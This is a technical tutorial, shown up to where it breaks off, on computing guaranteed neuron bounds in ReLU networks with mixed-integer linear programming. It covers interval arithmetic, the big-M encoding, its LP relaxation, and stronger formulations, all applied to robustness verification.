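# Computing neuron bounds in neural networks with mixed-integer linear programming

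## What neuron bounds are and what they are for

A neuron bound is a guaranteed lower or upper limit on the value a neuron in a neural network can take when the network's input ranges over a given set. Proofs about trained networks depend on these bounds, for instance a proof that no small change to an image will change the label the network assigns to it. Optimisation models that contain a trained network also need them. Loose bounds take little computation, but tighter ones take more. One way to get tighter bounds is to write the network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a type of optimisation problem for which mature solvers exist, and have a solver minimise and then maximise the value of one neuron at a time.

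### The network, the input region and the robustness question

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer, with no loops. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant, its bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation. An activation function then turns the pre-activation into the neuron's output. The activation function here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. For layer $k$,

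$$z^{(k)} = W^{(k)} a^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad a^{(k)} = \max(0,\, z^{(k)}),$$

where $a^{(0)}$ is the input, $W^{(k)}$ holds the weights, $b^{(k)}$ the biases, $z^{(k)}$ the pre-activations and $a^{(k)}$ the outputs. The last layer usually has no ReLU, and a classifier chooses the label whose final value is largest. "Neuron bounds" will mean bounds on the pre-activation $z$ unless the text says otherwise. Bounds on the output follow at once: if $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, then $a$ lies between $\max(0,l)$ and $\max(0,u)$.

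The network is already trained, so its weights are fixed and only the input varies. A bound must hold for every input in a set called the input region. In the usual example, the region is built from one greyscale image by letting each pixel's value change independently by at most a small amount $\epsilon$, while staying between 0 and 1. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a pixel of value 0.5 can take any value from 0.4 to 0.6, and a pixel of value 0.95 any value from 0.85 to 1. The region is then a box with one dimension per pixel, or 784 dimensions for a 28 × 28 image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits.

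The robustness question is whether the network gives every image in that box the same label. An image in the box that gets a different label is an adversarial example. In *SART*, Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) minimise the correct label's final value minus a rival label's over the box. If the minimum is positive for every rival, the network is robust on the box. This difference is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant, so one can treat it as one more neuron and use the sign of its minimum to determine robustness against that rival.

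Trying many inputs cannot prove a bound on a neuron, because an untried input might still push the neuron past every value observed. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, compared a strong gradient-based attack with their MILP verifier. On one MNIST classifier with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the attack found adversarial examples for 4.11% of the test images. The verifier found them for 4.38% and proved that the remaining images had none. On a differently trained network, the attack reached 11.51% and the verifier at least 14.36%.

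### Sound, exact, complete

A bound is sound if no input in the region violates it, however loose it is. For example, a lower bound of minus one million is probably sound for most neurons, but it is too loose to be useful for any of them. A sound bound is exact if some input in the region attains it, and tight if it is close to exact.

The same vocabulary applies to verifiers, the programs that try to prove properties of networks. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) defines a verifier as sound if everything it establishes is true. A complete verifier also finds either a proof or a counterexample for every question, given enough time. An incomplete verifier sometimes has to return "unknown", because it reasons about a larger set of outputs than the network can produce, and a violation among the extra outputs may not correspond to any real input.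 Sound but loose bounds can therefore prevent a proof, but they can never lead to a false one. In practice, a complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some questions open, as Tjeng and colleagues point out.

Two kinds of optimisation problem recur throughout. A linear program (LP) maximises or minimises a weighted sum of real variables, subject to linear equations and inequalities. Solvers handle LPs efficiently. A MILP also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. A variable that can only be 0 or 1 can express a choice between two cases, such as whether a ReLU's output equals its pre-activation or zero. MILPs are NP-hard, and Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) note in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* that the best known algorithms can take exponential time. Twenty 0-or-1 variables allow about a million combinations, although a solver normally rules out most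 of them without checking each one.

### Interval arithmetic and where it loses accuracy

The cheapest bounds in common use need no solver. Suppose every output $a_j$ of the previous layer lies in a known interval $[\ell_j, u_j]$. The weighted sum cannot be smaller than the value it would have if every positive weight met the lower end of its interval and every negative weight the upper end. For neuron $i$ this gives

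$$L_i = b_i + \sum_j \left( w_{ij}^{+}\,\ell_j + w_{ij}^{-}\,u_j \right), \qquad U_i = b_i + \sum_j \left( w_{ij}^{+}\,u_j + w_{ij}^{-}\,\ell_j \right),$$

with $w^{+} = \max(w,0)$ and $w^{-} = \min(w,0)$. Replacing negative ends with zero gives the interval for the neuron's output, and the next layer starts from there. One pass through the network bounds every neuron.

The formula gives exact bounds in the first hidden layer when the input region is a box, because the inputs vary independently and some corner of the box combines all the worst cases. From the second layer on, the previous layer's outputs all depend on the same network input, but the formula takes the worst case of each output separately, even when no single input produces all those worst cases.

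A small network from *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) shows the effect and is the running example here. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two final values. Each hidden neuron has two variables, one for its pre-activation and one for its output.

| Variable | Definition | Interval bounds |
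|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | [0, 2] |
| $x_4$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | [−1, 1] |
| $x_5$ | ReLU($x_3$) | [0, 2] |
| $x_6$ | ReLU($x_4$) | [0, 1] |
| $x_7$ | $x_5 - x_6 + 1$ | [0, 3] |
| $x_8$ | $x_5 - x_6 - 1$ | [−2, 1] |
| $x_9$ | ReLU($x_7$) | [0, 3] |
| $x_{10}$ | ReLU($x_8$) | [0, 1] |
| $x_{11}$ | $2x_9 + x_{10} + 1.25$ | [1.25, 8.25] |
| $x_{12}$ | $x_9 - x_{10} + 1$ | [0, 4] |

The formula computes the lower bound of $x_7$ by setting $x_5$ to its minimum of 0 and $x_6$ to its maximum of 1, which gives 0 − 1 + 1 = 0. No input brings $x_7$ down to 0, because $x_5 = 0$ only when both inputs are 0, and then $x_6$ is 0 as well. The upper bound of 3 is exact, since the input (1, 1) attains it.

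The slack then carries over to the bounds of later neurons and can grow. For $x_{12}$ to reach its upper bound of 4, $x_9$ would have to be 3 while $x_{10}$ is 0. This is impossible because $x_8$ always equals $x_7 - 2$, so an $x_9$ of 3 forces $x_{10}$ to be 1. Urban and Miné explain that, in general, putting a box around a set of points adds spurious points, and each further step can add more.

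Singh and colleagues ask whether the first final value exceeds the second for every input in the region. (Their network applies a last ReLU to both, which changes nothing here because neither is ever negative.) The interval bounds, $x_{11} \geq 1.25$ and $x_{12} \leq 4$, are too loose to prove this property, but the network is small enough to prove it by hand. Subtracting the definitions gives $x_{11} - x_{12} = x_9 + 2x_{10} + 0.25$, which is at least 0.25 because ReLU outputs are never negative. This treats the margin as a neuron of its own, and it works because the shared terms cancel before the bounds are computed. The bounds on hidden neurons such as $x_7$ stay as loose as before, and in a deeper network the slack from those layers would still reach the margin.

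*Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues, 2023) includes a cruder, "naive" bound that assigns a single number to a whole layer. This number is the largest row sum of absolute weights, multiplied by the largest upper bound in the previous layer, plus the largest absolute bias. On the toy network, it confines both $x_7$ and $x_8$ to the interval from −5 to 5. These bounds are also sound, but they no longer show that $x_7$ cannot be negative.

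### What the bounds are for

That last fact matters because the signs of a neuron's bounds determine how much work the neuron adds. If the lower bound is zero or more, the ReLU passes its pre-activation through unchanged over the whole region. If the upper bound is zero or less, the output is always zero. In both cases the neuron is stable and one linear equation describes it. If the lower bound is negative and the upper bound is positive, the neuron is unstable, and either piece of the ReLU may apply. According to Xu and colleagues, exact verification usually uses one binary variable for each unstable neuron. In the toy network, $x_3$ and $x_7$ are stable, and $x_4$ and $x_8$ are unstable. The naive bounds would make $x_7$ count as unstable too, so stability depends on the bounds used, and tighter bounds can make an unstable neuron stable.

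On real networks most ReLUs can turn out stable. Tjeng and colleagues found that in an MNIST convolutional network with 48,064 ReLUs, an average of only 312 per image remained unstable at $\epsilon = 0.1$. They also tested two MNIST networks that shared an architecture of 4,804 ReLUs but were trained differently. One averaged 121 unstable ReLUs and took 3.5 seconds per image to verify, while the other averaged 546 and took 136 seconds. The unstable count does not fully explain this difference, because the verifier could also rule out more rival labels in advance on the faster network (6.6 against 3.1 on average). Still, the unstable count predicts difficulty better than network size does. Another MNIST network had only 500 ReLUs, 298 of them unstable, and took 312 seconds per image.

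Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, report a similar reversal with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that has won several yearly competitions. With a limit of 2,000 seconds, it left half of the images undecided on a network with 500 ReLUs, but decided every image on a network with 107,496 ReLUs that had been trained to be easy to verify.

For the neurons that stay unstable, the bounds become constants in the MILP. The standard encoding of a ReLU, the big-M encoding, consists of four linear inequalities and a binary variable, and its constants limit how far the pre-activation can go in each direction. The encoding is correct with any sound bounds, but Badilla and colleagues stress that very large constants can slow the solver down, because its search relies on the LP obtained by letting the binary variables take fractional values, and large constants make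 that LP a poor approximation of the MILP. An unsound bound is worse because it removes behaviour that the network really has, and a solver could then "prove" a property that is false.

Bounds also determine how loose a convex relaxation is. Incomplete verifiers avoid binary variables by replacing the bent graph of the ReLU with a convex region that contains it. The tightest such region for a single neuron is a triangle with corners at $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$, whose upper edge is

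$$a \leq \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

At $z = 0$ the true output is 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to $-lu/(u-l)$. For $x_8$, with bounds −2 and 1, this maximum is 2/3. A lower bound of −1 would reduce it to 1/2, and if either bound were zero, the triangle would match the true graph exactly. Liao and colleagues prove what they call a folklore result, that letting the binary variable in the MILP encoding take fractional values yields this same triangle. Loose bounds therefore hurt both complete and incomplete methods by enlarging the triangle.

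Better bounds can tighten a relaxation only so far. Even with exact bounds, an unstable neuron's triangle has some area, and relaxing each neuron separately discards the relations between neurons. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) calls this limit the convex relaxation barrier and overcomes it with inequalities that involve several neurons at once.

The MILP therefore uses neuron bounds and can also compute them. To bound a hidden neuron, one keeps the constraints and makes that neuron's pre-activation the objective, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes. This is not circular, because a neuron depends only on earlier layers. One computes the bounds layer by layer from the input, and each layer's bounds supply the constants for the next.

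### Where the idea came from

Formal verification of neural networks predates the use of MILP for it. Urban and Miné credit the first method to Pulina and Tacchella, who in 2010 checked a network with one hidden layer of three neurons using a solver for logical formulas that contain arithmetic. Ehlers later computed interval bounds for every neuron as the first step of a similar search.

The MILP verifiers appeared almost together in 2017. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, sought the largest perturbation a classifier tolerates. They used interval arithmetic to keep the constants small and to remove binary variables whose values the bounds already determined. Together with their other encoding heuristics, this made the solver about a hundred times faster than a plain encoding did. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability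 analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, checked whether a network can ever produce a given output, and required only that their constant be "sufficiently large". Dutta and colleagues sought the range of a network's output. Their method uses gradient steps to find a high output value, then uses a MILP to check whether any input produces an output that exceeds it by a chosen tolerance, and repeats until none does.

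In *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, Fischetti and Jo (2017) solved twice for every neuron, layer by layer. They computed the bounds once for each network and saved them to a file for any later optimisation over that network. Tjeng and colleagues instead computed new bounds for the small box around each image, starting with interval arithmetic and using LPs only for neurons it left unstable. When they computed bounds over all valid images and imposed the box only afterwards, the mean time per image on one classifier rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds, not counting the hour it took to compute the reusable bounds.

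## Encoding the network as a mixed-integer linear program

Most of a ReLU network can be written directly as linear constraints in a MILP. Each pre-activation is a weighted sum, so it takes one linear equation. A box-shaped input region takes two inequalities per input. Tjeng and colleagues point out that convolutions, average pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks are also linear, as is batch normalisation after training. Only the ReLUs need more than linear constraints, because linear constraints always describe a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, and the bent graph of a ReLU is not convex.

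### The big-M encoding of a ReLU

Consider one neuron with pre-activation $z$ and output $a = \max(0, z)$, and suppose that $l \leq z \leq u$ are sound bounds with $l$ negative and $u$ positive. The big-M encoding adds a binary variable $\delta$ and four inequalities:

$$a \geq 0, \qquad a \geq z, \qquad a \leq u\,\delta, \qquad a \leq z - l\,(1-\delta), \qquad \delta \in \{0,1\}.$$

The binary variable selects which piece of the ReLU applies, and the proof that the encoding is exact takes its two values in turn.

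Suppose $\delta = 0$. Then $a \leq u\delta$ becomes $a \leq 0$, and since $a \geq 0$, we get $a = 0$. Because $a \geq z$, the pre-activation $z$ cannot be positive, so zero is the correct output. The fourth inequality becomes $0 \leq z - l$, which holds because $l$ is a lower bound on $z$.

Suppose $\delta = 1$. The fourth inequality becomes $a \leq z$. Combined with $a \geq z$, this gives $a = z$. Since $a \geq 0$, the pre-activation $z$ cannot be negative, so the output is again correct. The third inequality only requires $z \leq u$.

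So the constraints admit only correct outputs. For the bounds to be sound, the constraints must also admit every correct output. Gokavarapu (2025) proves both directions in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*. The second direction follows from checking each $z$ between $l$ and $u$. If $z$ is negative, $\delta = 0$ and $a = 0$ satisfy all four inequalities. If $z$ is positive, $\delta = 1$ and $a = z$ satisfy them. If $z = 0$, both values of $\delta$ work and give the same output.

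The name "big-M" comes from the letter traditionally used for a constant large enough to make an inequality non-binding. Here those constants are $-l$ and $u$. Some early verifiers, including that of Cheng and colleagues, used a single constant $M = \max(-l, u)$ for both. Tjeng and colleagues found that doing so on one MNIST classifier raised the mean time per image from 3.5 to 4,598 seconds, and 3% of the images reached the time limit. Nearly all of the extra time went into computing the bounds, before the solver started on the robustness question.

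For a stable neuron, the single equation $a = z$ or $a = 0$ replaces the four inequalities and the binary variable. The full encoding would still be correct, but wasteful. If $u$ is negative, $0 \leq a \leq u\delta$ forces $\delta = 0$, and if $l$ is positive, $z \leq a \leq z - l(1-\delta)$ forces $\delta = 1$.

### The toy network as a MILP

In the toy network, the equations $x_5 = x_3$ and $x_9 = x_7$ describe the two stable ReLUs. The pre-activation $x_4$ lies in [−1, 1], and the constraints for its output $x_6$ are

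$$x_6 \geq 0, \qquad x_6 \geq x_4, \qquad x_6 \leq \delta, \qquad x_6 \leq x_4 + 1 - \delta, \qquad \delta \in \{0,1\}.$$

At the input (0.25, 0.75), $x_4$ is −0.5. Setting $\delta = 1$ would require $x_6 \leq -0.5$, which contradicts $x_6 \geq 0$, so $\delta$ must be 0 and $x_6$ is 0. At (0.75, 0.25), $x_4$ is 0.5. Setting $\delta = 0$ would require $x_6 \leq 0$, which contradicts $x_6 \geq 0.5$, so $\delta$ must be 1 and $x_6$ is 0.5.

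The rest of the program up to the second hidden layer consists of the input box and the definitions:

$$0 \leq x_1, x_2 \leq 1, \quad x_3 = x_1 + x_2, \quad x_4 = x_1 - x_2, \quad x_5 = x_3,$$
$$x_7 = x_5 - x_6 + 1, \quad x_8 = x_5 - x_6 - 1.$$

One binary variable is enough to describe $x_7$ and $x_8$ exactly. The final values $x_{11}$ and $x_{12}$ need a second one, for the ReLU of $x_8$.

Fixing every binary variable reduces each ReLU to one of its linear pieces, so the whole network becomes a single linear function on the part of the input region where those values apply. Substituting $\delta = 1$, which requires $x_1 \geq x_2$, gives $x_7 = 2x_2 + 1$, and substituting $\delta = 0$ gives $x_7 = x_1 + x_2 + 1$. The full toy network has two binary variables, and all four combinations of their values occur somewhere in the input square. Gokavarapu proves that, in general, the behaviour of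 a ReLU network is a union of polyhedra (sets defined by linear inequalities), one for each combination of active and inactive neurons, and that the network is linear on each. With 300 unstable neurons there can be $2^{300}$ polyhedra, but the MILP describes them all with a few inequalities per neuron.

### What a wrong bound does

The proof above assumed that $l$ and $u$ were sound, but the constraints enforce these bounds even if they are not. When $\delta = 1$, the constraints give $a = z$ and $a \leq u$, so $z$ cannot exceed $u$. When $\delta = 0$, they give $0 \leq z - l$, so $z$ cannot fall below $l$. If the real network can produce a pre-activation outside the interval, the MILP silently excludes the inputs that produce it.

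Suppose someone encodes the ReLU of $x_8$ with an upper bound of 0.5, although its true maximum is 1. The constraints then exclude every input with $x_8$ above 0.5, including (1, 1). Because $x_7$ always equals $x_8 + 2$, it can reach only 2.5, and the maximum of $x_{11} = 2x_9 + x_{10} + 1.25$ becomes 5 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 6.75. The solver reports 6.75 as a proven optimum without any warning, but the network produces 8.25 at (1, 1). In a deeper network, the false 6.75 would become a constant in the next layer's constraints and exclude more inputs.

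A wrong bound can also make an unstable neuron look stable. If the claimed upper bound of $x_8$ were zero or less, the encoding would replace $x_{10}$ with the constant 0. Unless the MILP also included the false bound as a constraint, the input (1, 1) would remain feasible but give $x_{11} = 7.25$, so the MILP would describe a different network.

Tjeng and colleagues state robustness as a feasibility problem. A solution is an input in the box that the network labels wrongly, and if no solution exists, the image counts as robust. An unsound bound can lead to a false proof of robustness because it may exclude the only adversarial example. It is therefore safer to use bounds that are slightly too wide, with enough margin to cover solver tolerances and rounding errors.

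### The LP relaxation is a triangle

Letting $\delta$ take any value from 0 to 1 gives the encoding's LP relaxation. To find out which pairs $(z, a)$ this LP allows, one eliminates $\delta$. The inequality $a \leq u\delta$ gives a lower limit on $\delta$, and $a \leq z - l(1-\delta)$ gives an upper limit, since $l$ is negative:

$$\frac{a}{u} \;\leq\; \delta \;\leq\; \frac{z - l - a}{-l}.$$

A suitable $\delta$ can exist only if the left side is no larger than the right. Multiplying out and collecting the terms in $a$ gives

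$$a \leq \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

Conversely, any point that satisfies this inequality together with $a \geq 0$, $a \geq z$ and $l \leq z \leq u$ is feasible for the LP with $\delta = a/u$, which lies between 0 and 1. The LP relaxation is therefore exactly the triangle from the previous section. Liao and colleagues derive the same edge differently. For a fixed $z$, the upper bound $u\delta$ rises with $\delta$ and the upper bound $z - l(1-\delta)$ falls, so the output can be largest where the two bounds are equal, at $\delta = (z-l)/(u-l)$.

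The base of the triangle runs from $l$ to 0 and its height is $u$, so its area is $|l|\,u/2$. The true graph has no area, so this number is a simple measure of how much spurious behaviour the relaxation adds. For $x_8$, three methods that need increasing amounts of computation give different lower bounds. Interval arithmetic gives −2. DeepZ, an incomplete verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, gives −1.5. It propagates linear expressions with shared variables instead of separate intervals. In the work that the toy network comes from, Singh and colleagues improve the bound to −1 with a MILP over the first two layers, and the input (0, 0) attains that value.

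| Source of the lower bound | Bounds on $x_8$ | Upper edge of the triangle | Largest output at $z = 0$ | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [−2, 1] | $(z+2)/3$ | 0.67 | 1 |
| DeepZ | [−1.5, 1] | $(z+1.5)/2.5$ | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| MILP | [−1, 1] | $(z+1)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The triangle's area is proportional to the product of the two bounds, so halving both divides it by four. The area is still only a rough guide to how much precision the relaxation loses, because the triangle's two lower edges coincide with the ReLU and only its upper edge is loose. Liao and colleagues observe that the relaxation of a neuron loses nothing if the LP's objective pushes that neuron's output down, since the output then takes its true value; the error appears when the objective pushes the output up.

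Faster methods use shapes larger than the triangle. DeepZ encloses the ReLU in a parallelogram. Its upper side is the triangle's upper edge, and its lower side is the parallel line through the origin. The parallelogram's area is $|l|\,u$, twice that of the triangle. For $x_6$ it allows outputs down to −0.5, although a ReLU's output is never negative. DeepPoly, another incomplete verifier, keeps the triangle's upper edge but only one of its two lower edges.

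The symmetric constant $M$ also makes the LP relaxation looser. Replacing $l$ and $u$ with $-M$ and $M$ changes the upper edge to $(z+M)/2$. For example, $x_8$ has bounds −2 and 1, so $M$ is 2. At $z = 0$, the LP then allows outputs up to 1, compared with 0.67 for the asymmetric version. At $z = 1$, it allows outputs up to 1.5, while the asymmetric version allows only the exact value, 1.

### Where the triangle stops being the best description

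The triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph, the smallest convex set that contains it. The triangle's three corners lie on the graph, so any convex set that contains the graph must contain the corners and therefore the whole triangle.

This argument treats the output as a function of the pre-activation alone, but a neuron is a function of all its inputs, and many different inputs share the same pre-activation. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a neuron with two inputs $v_1$ and $v_2$, each between 0 and 1, and pre-activation $z = v_1 + v_2 - 1.5$, which ranges from −1.5 to 0.5. At the input (1, 0), $z$ is −0.5 and the true output is 0, but the triangle allows outputs up to $0.5 \times (-0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 0.25$.

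The value 0.25 is the average of the outputs at (0, 0) and (1, 1), which are 0 and 0.5, and it belongs to their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). The pre-activation there is −0.5, the same as at (1, 0). Because the triangle depends only on $z$, it also allows 0.25 at (1, 0). But (1, 0) is a corner of the input square and not an average of any other points in it, so the convex hull over both inputs allows only the true output there. The inequality $a \leq 0.5\,v_2$ holds for every real input of this neuron and excludes the output 0.25 at (1, 0).

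The error can be much larger with more inputs. In a second example from Anderson and colleagues, a neuron adds up $n$ inputs, each between −1 and 1. If half of the inputs are 1 and the other half are −1, the pre-activation and the output are both 0, and the convex hull over the inputs allows only that output. The triangle, with bounds $-n$ and $n$, allows outputs up to $n/2$. For 100 inputs, that is an error of up to 50, even though the pre-activation bounds are exact.

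In integer programming, a formulation is sharp if its LP relaxation, projected onto the original variables, is the convex hull of the set it models. It is ideal if, in addition, the binary variables are 0 or 1 at every corner of the relaxation. The big-M encoding is ideal for a ReLU with a single bounded input, but when the input is a weighted sum of several variables, the encoding is in general not even sharp.

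### Stronger formulations and their size

Anderson and colleagues derive an ideal formulation for a ReLU neuron whose inputs range over a box. It keeps the single binary variable and adds inequalities. Let the neuron have inputs $v_1, \dots, v_n$, weights $w_i$ and bias $b$, and let each term $w_i v_i$ range from $m_i$ to $M_i$. For every subset $I$ of the inputs, the following inequality holds:

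$$a \;\leq\; \sum_{i \in I} \bigl( w_i v_i - (1-\delta)\, m_i \bigr) \;+\; \delta \Bigl( b + \sum_{i \notin I} M_i \Bigr).$$

If $\delta = 0$, the right side is a sum of non-negative terms, so an output of 0 satisfies the inequality. If $\delta = 1$, the right side is the pre-activation with some of its terms replaced by their maxima, so it cannot be smaller than the output. Choosing $I$ empty gives $a \leq u\delta$, and choosing all inputs gives $a \leq z - l(1-\delta)$, where $l$ and $u$ come from interval arithmetic. The big-M encoding uses only these two members of the family.

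In the example with $z = v_1 + v_2 - 1.5$, the subset that contains only the second input gives $a \leq v_2 - 0.5\delta$. Adding this to the constraint $a \leq 0.5\delta$ gives $2a \leq v_2$, which is the missing inequality $a \leq 0.5\,v_2$.

There are $2^n$ subsets, far too many to write down for a neuron with hundreds of inputs. A solver can begin with the big-M encoding, solve the LP and add only the inequality that the current LP solution violates most. Finding this inequality takes one pass over the inputs, because each input contributes to the right side separately. Input $i$ belongs in $I$ if $w_i v_i - (1-\delta)m_i$ is smaller than $\delta M_i$, and outside $I$ otherwise. Anderson and colleagues report that with a few rounds of such additions, the commercial solver Gurobi finished verification problems on MNIST networks orders of magnitude faster.

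Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, describe the same convex hull without the binary variable, using inequalities that contain only the neuron's inputs and output. The two-input example has two upper limits, $a \leq 0.5\,v_1$ and $a \leq 0.5\,v_2$. A neuron with $n$ inputs can have up to $\lceil n/2 \rceil \binom{n}{\lceil n/2 \rceil}$ of them, or about 1.8 million for 20 inputs, but again one can find a violated inequality in time proportional to $n$. This relaxation is no tighter than the LP relaxation of the ideal formulation, but bound propagation methods, which cannot include an auxiliary variable, can use it too. On a set of public benchmark networks, a propagation method with these inequalities verified more images than an LP with the triangle relaxation at every neuron. That LP had been the limit for methods that relax each ReLU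 through its pre-activation alone. The propagation method is still incomplete because it has no binary variables.

Tsay, Kronqvist and colleagues propose formulations between the big-M encoding and the convex hull in *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*. They split a neuron's inputs into $N$ groups and introduce one continuous variable per group, which equals the group's share of the weighted sum when the neuron is active and zero when it is not. The formulation is as tight as the big-M encoding with one group, becomes strictly tighter whenever a group is split, and gives the convex hull with one group per input. In the inequality above, $N$ groups correspond to the $2^N$ subsets that never divide a group.

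| Formulation | Extra variables per unstable neuron | Inequalities per unstable neuron | LP relaxation of the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M | 1 binary | 4 | Triangle |
| Anderson and colleagues | 1 binary | Up to about $2^n$, added as needed | Convex hull over the input box |
| Tjandraatmadja and colleagues | None | Up to $\lceil n/2 \rceil \binom{n}{\lceil n/2 \rceil}$ upper limits, added as needed | The same convex hull, with no exact version |
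| Tsay and colleagues, $N$ groups | 1 binary, $N$ continuous | About $4N$ | Between the triangle and the convex hull |

A tighter relaxation lets the solver discard parts of its search sooner, but each LP in that search becomes larger and slower to solve. The experiments of Tsay and colleagues show both effects. For 100 MNIST images and a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, they searched for the perturbation that most favours a wrong label, with a limit of one hour per image. The big-M encoding solved 38 of the problems, two groups solved 59 and four groups solved 48. On a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, big-M solved 40 verification problems, two groups solved 72 and four groups solved 35. Over all their tests, they report solving 25% more problems, with an average speed-up of 2.2 on the solved ones. The solver settings were not identical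 in the verification tests, because they switched off Gurobi's own added inequalities for the partitioned versions, which did not seem to benefit from them. They also tried adding the inequalities of Anderson and colleagues to the big-M encoding at various frequencies during the search. At most of these frequencies, it still solved fewer problems than two or four groups did.

These results, obtained on networks of modest size, favour moderate strengthening over either extreme. The stronger formulations still need good neuron bounds, because each requires an interval for every input or group of inputs, and for a neuron in a deeper layer those intervals are bounds on earlier neurons. The "tightest possible" relaxation is tightest only for a single neuron whose inputs fill a box. The outputs of a hidden layer do not, because they all depend on the same network input. Tsay and colleagues recover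 some of that dependence by computing the range of each group with LPs over the preceding layers, which takes $2N + 2$ LPs per neuron instead of two. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, relax several ReLUs of a layer jointly for the same reason. The big-M encoding remains the usual choice in MILP verifiers, and makes it simple to keep the binary variables of some neurons and relax the others.

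### Max-pooling and other piecewise-linear functions

Many image networks contain max-pooling units, which output the largest of a small block of values. For $y = \max(x_1, \dots, x_m)$ with bounds $l_i \leq x_i \leq u_i$, Tjeng and colleagues use one binary variable per candidate. They first remove every candidate whose upper bound does not exceed the largest of the lower bounds, since it can never be needed as the maximum. For the rest they require

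$$y \geq x_i, \qquad y \leq x_i + (1-\delta_i)\,(u_{\max,-i} - l_i), \qquad \sum_i \delta_i = 1,$$

where $u_{\max,-i}$ is the largest upper bound among the other candidates. The variable that equals 1 picks the winner. For that candidate the two inequalities force $y = x_i$, and since $y$ is at least as large as all the others, the pick must be correct. For any other candidate, $x_i - l_i$ is non-negative, so the right side is at least $u_{\max,-i}$. That is no smaller than $y$, and the inequality has no effect.

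Suppose three values lie in [0, 2], [1, 3] and [−1, 0.5]. The largest lower bound is 1, so the third value cannot be the maximum and is excluded. The upper limits on $y$ from the other two are $y \leq x_1 + 3(1-\delta_1)$ and $y \leq x_2 + (1-\delta_2)$. If only one candidate remains, the unit is linear and needs no binary variable, as with a stable ReLU.

One can also rewrite the maximum with ReLUs, because $\max(p, q) = p + \mathrm{ReLU}(q - p)$. A block of four values then takes three ReLUs, each with its own bounds on the difference it takes as input. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) uses such a conversion and also expresses the property to be verified with maxima. At least one of two inequalities holds exactly when the larger of their margins is positive. For the robustness question, taking the maximum over all rival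 labels puts them into one MILP, and the removal step discards the labels whose final values can never be the largest.

Other functions with a few linear pieces can be written using ReLUs. The leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant $\alpha$, equals $\alpha z + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and needs one binary variable. A ReLU clipped at a ceiling $c$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z - c)$ and needs two binary variables if both ReLUs are unstable.

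### Sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$ and tanh are smooth curves that no finite number of linear pieces can reproduce exactly, so Bunel and colleagues exclude networks that use them. A MILP can still give sound bounds for such a network if it lets each sigmoid or tanh neuron's output take any value between two piecewise-linear functions, one that never lies above the curve and one that never lies below it.

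The choice of lines depends on the curvature of the sigmoid, which bends upwards for negative $z$ and downwards for positive $z$. Where it bends downwards, the chord between two points of the curve lies below it and any tangent lies above it. Where it bends upwards, the chord lies above and the tangent below. For a pre-activation between 0 and 2, the chord runs from 0.5 to about 0.881, and the tangent parallel to it lies about 0.041 higher. These two lines enclose the curve without a binary variable. Splitting the interval at 1 and using a chord and a tangent on each half reduces the largest gap to about 0.012, but requires one binary variable to record which half applies. An interval with 0 in its interior needs a split there, or lines that allow for the change in curvature.

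Pre-activation bounds matter here as they do for the ReLU. A narrower interval needs fewer segments for the same accuracy, or gives a smaller gap with the same number of segments. Singh and colleagues report that DeepZ, which uses propagation rather than MILP, also covers sigmoid and tanh, with enclosures tailored to each function.

The two lines must enclose the curve, not just approximate it. Replacing the sigmoid on [0, 2] with its chord gives an output of about 0.690 at $z = 1$ instead of the true 0.731. An upper bound computed from the chord alone could therefore be too low, for the same reason as one computed from a wrong $u$. If the lines enclose the curve, every real behaviour of the network remains feasible, so the solver's bounds are sound. These bounds are exact for the enclosure but may be loose for the real network, where the input that attains the MILP optimum may produce a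 less extreme value. Adding segments tightens the enclosure but requires more binary variables for every neuron.

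## Minimising and maximising one neuron

To get exact bounds on a hidden neuron, one solves two optimisation problems with the same constraints. One minimises the neuron's pre-activation and the other maximises it. For neuron $j$ of layer $k$ and an input region $X$, the lower bound is

$$
\begin{aligned}
l_j^{(k)} \;=\; \min \;\; & z_j^{(k)} \\
\text{subject to} \;\; & a^{(0)} \in X, \\
& z^{(i)} = W^{(i)} a^{(i-1)} + b^{(i)} \ \text{ and the ReLU encoding of layer } i, \quad i = 1, \dots, k-1, \\
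& z_j^{(k)} = \textstyle\sum_m W_{jm}^{(k)}\, a_m^{(k-1)} + b_j^{(k)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

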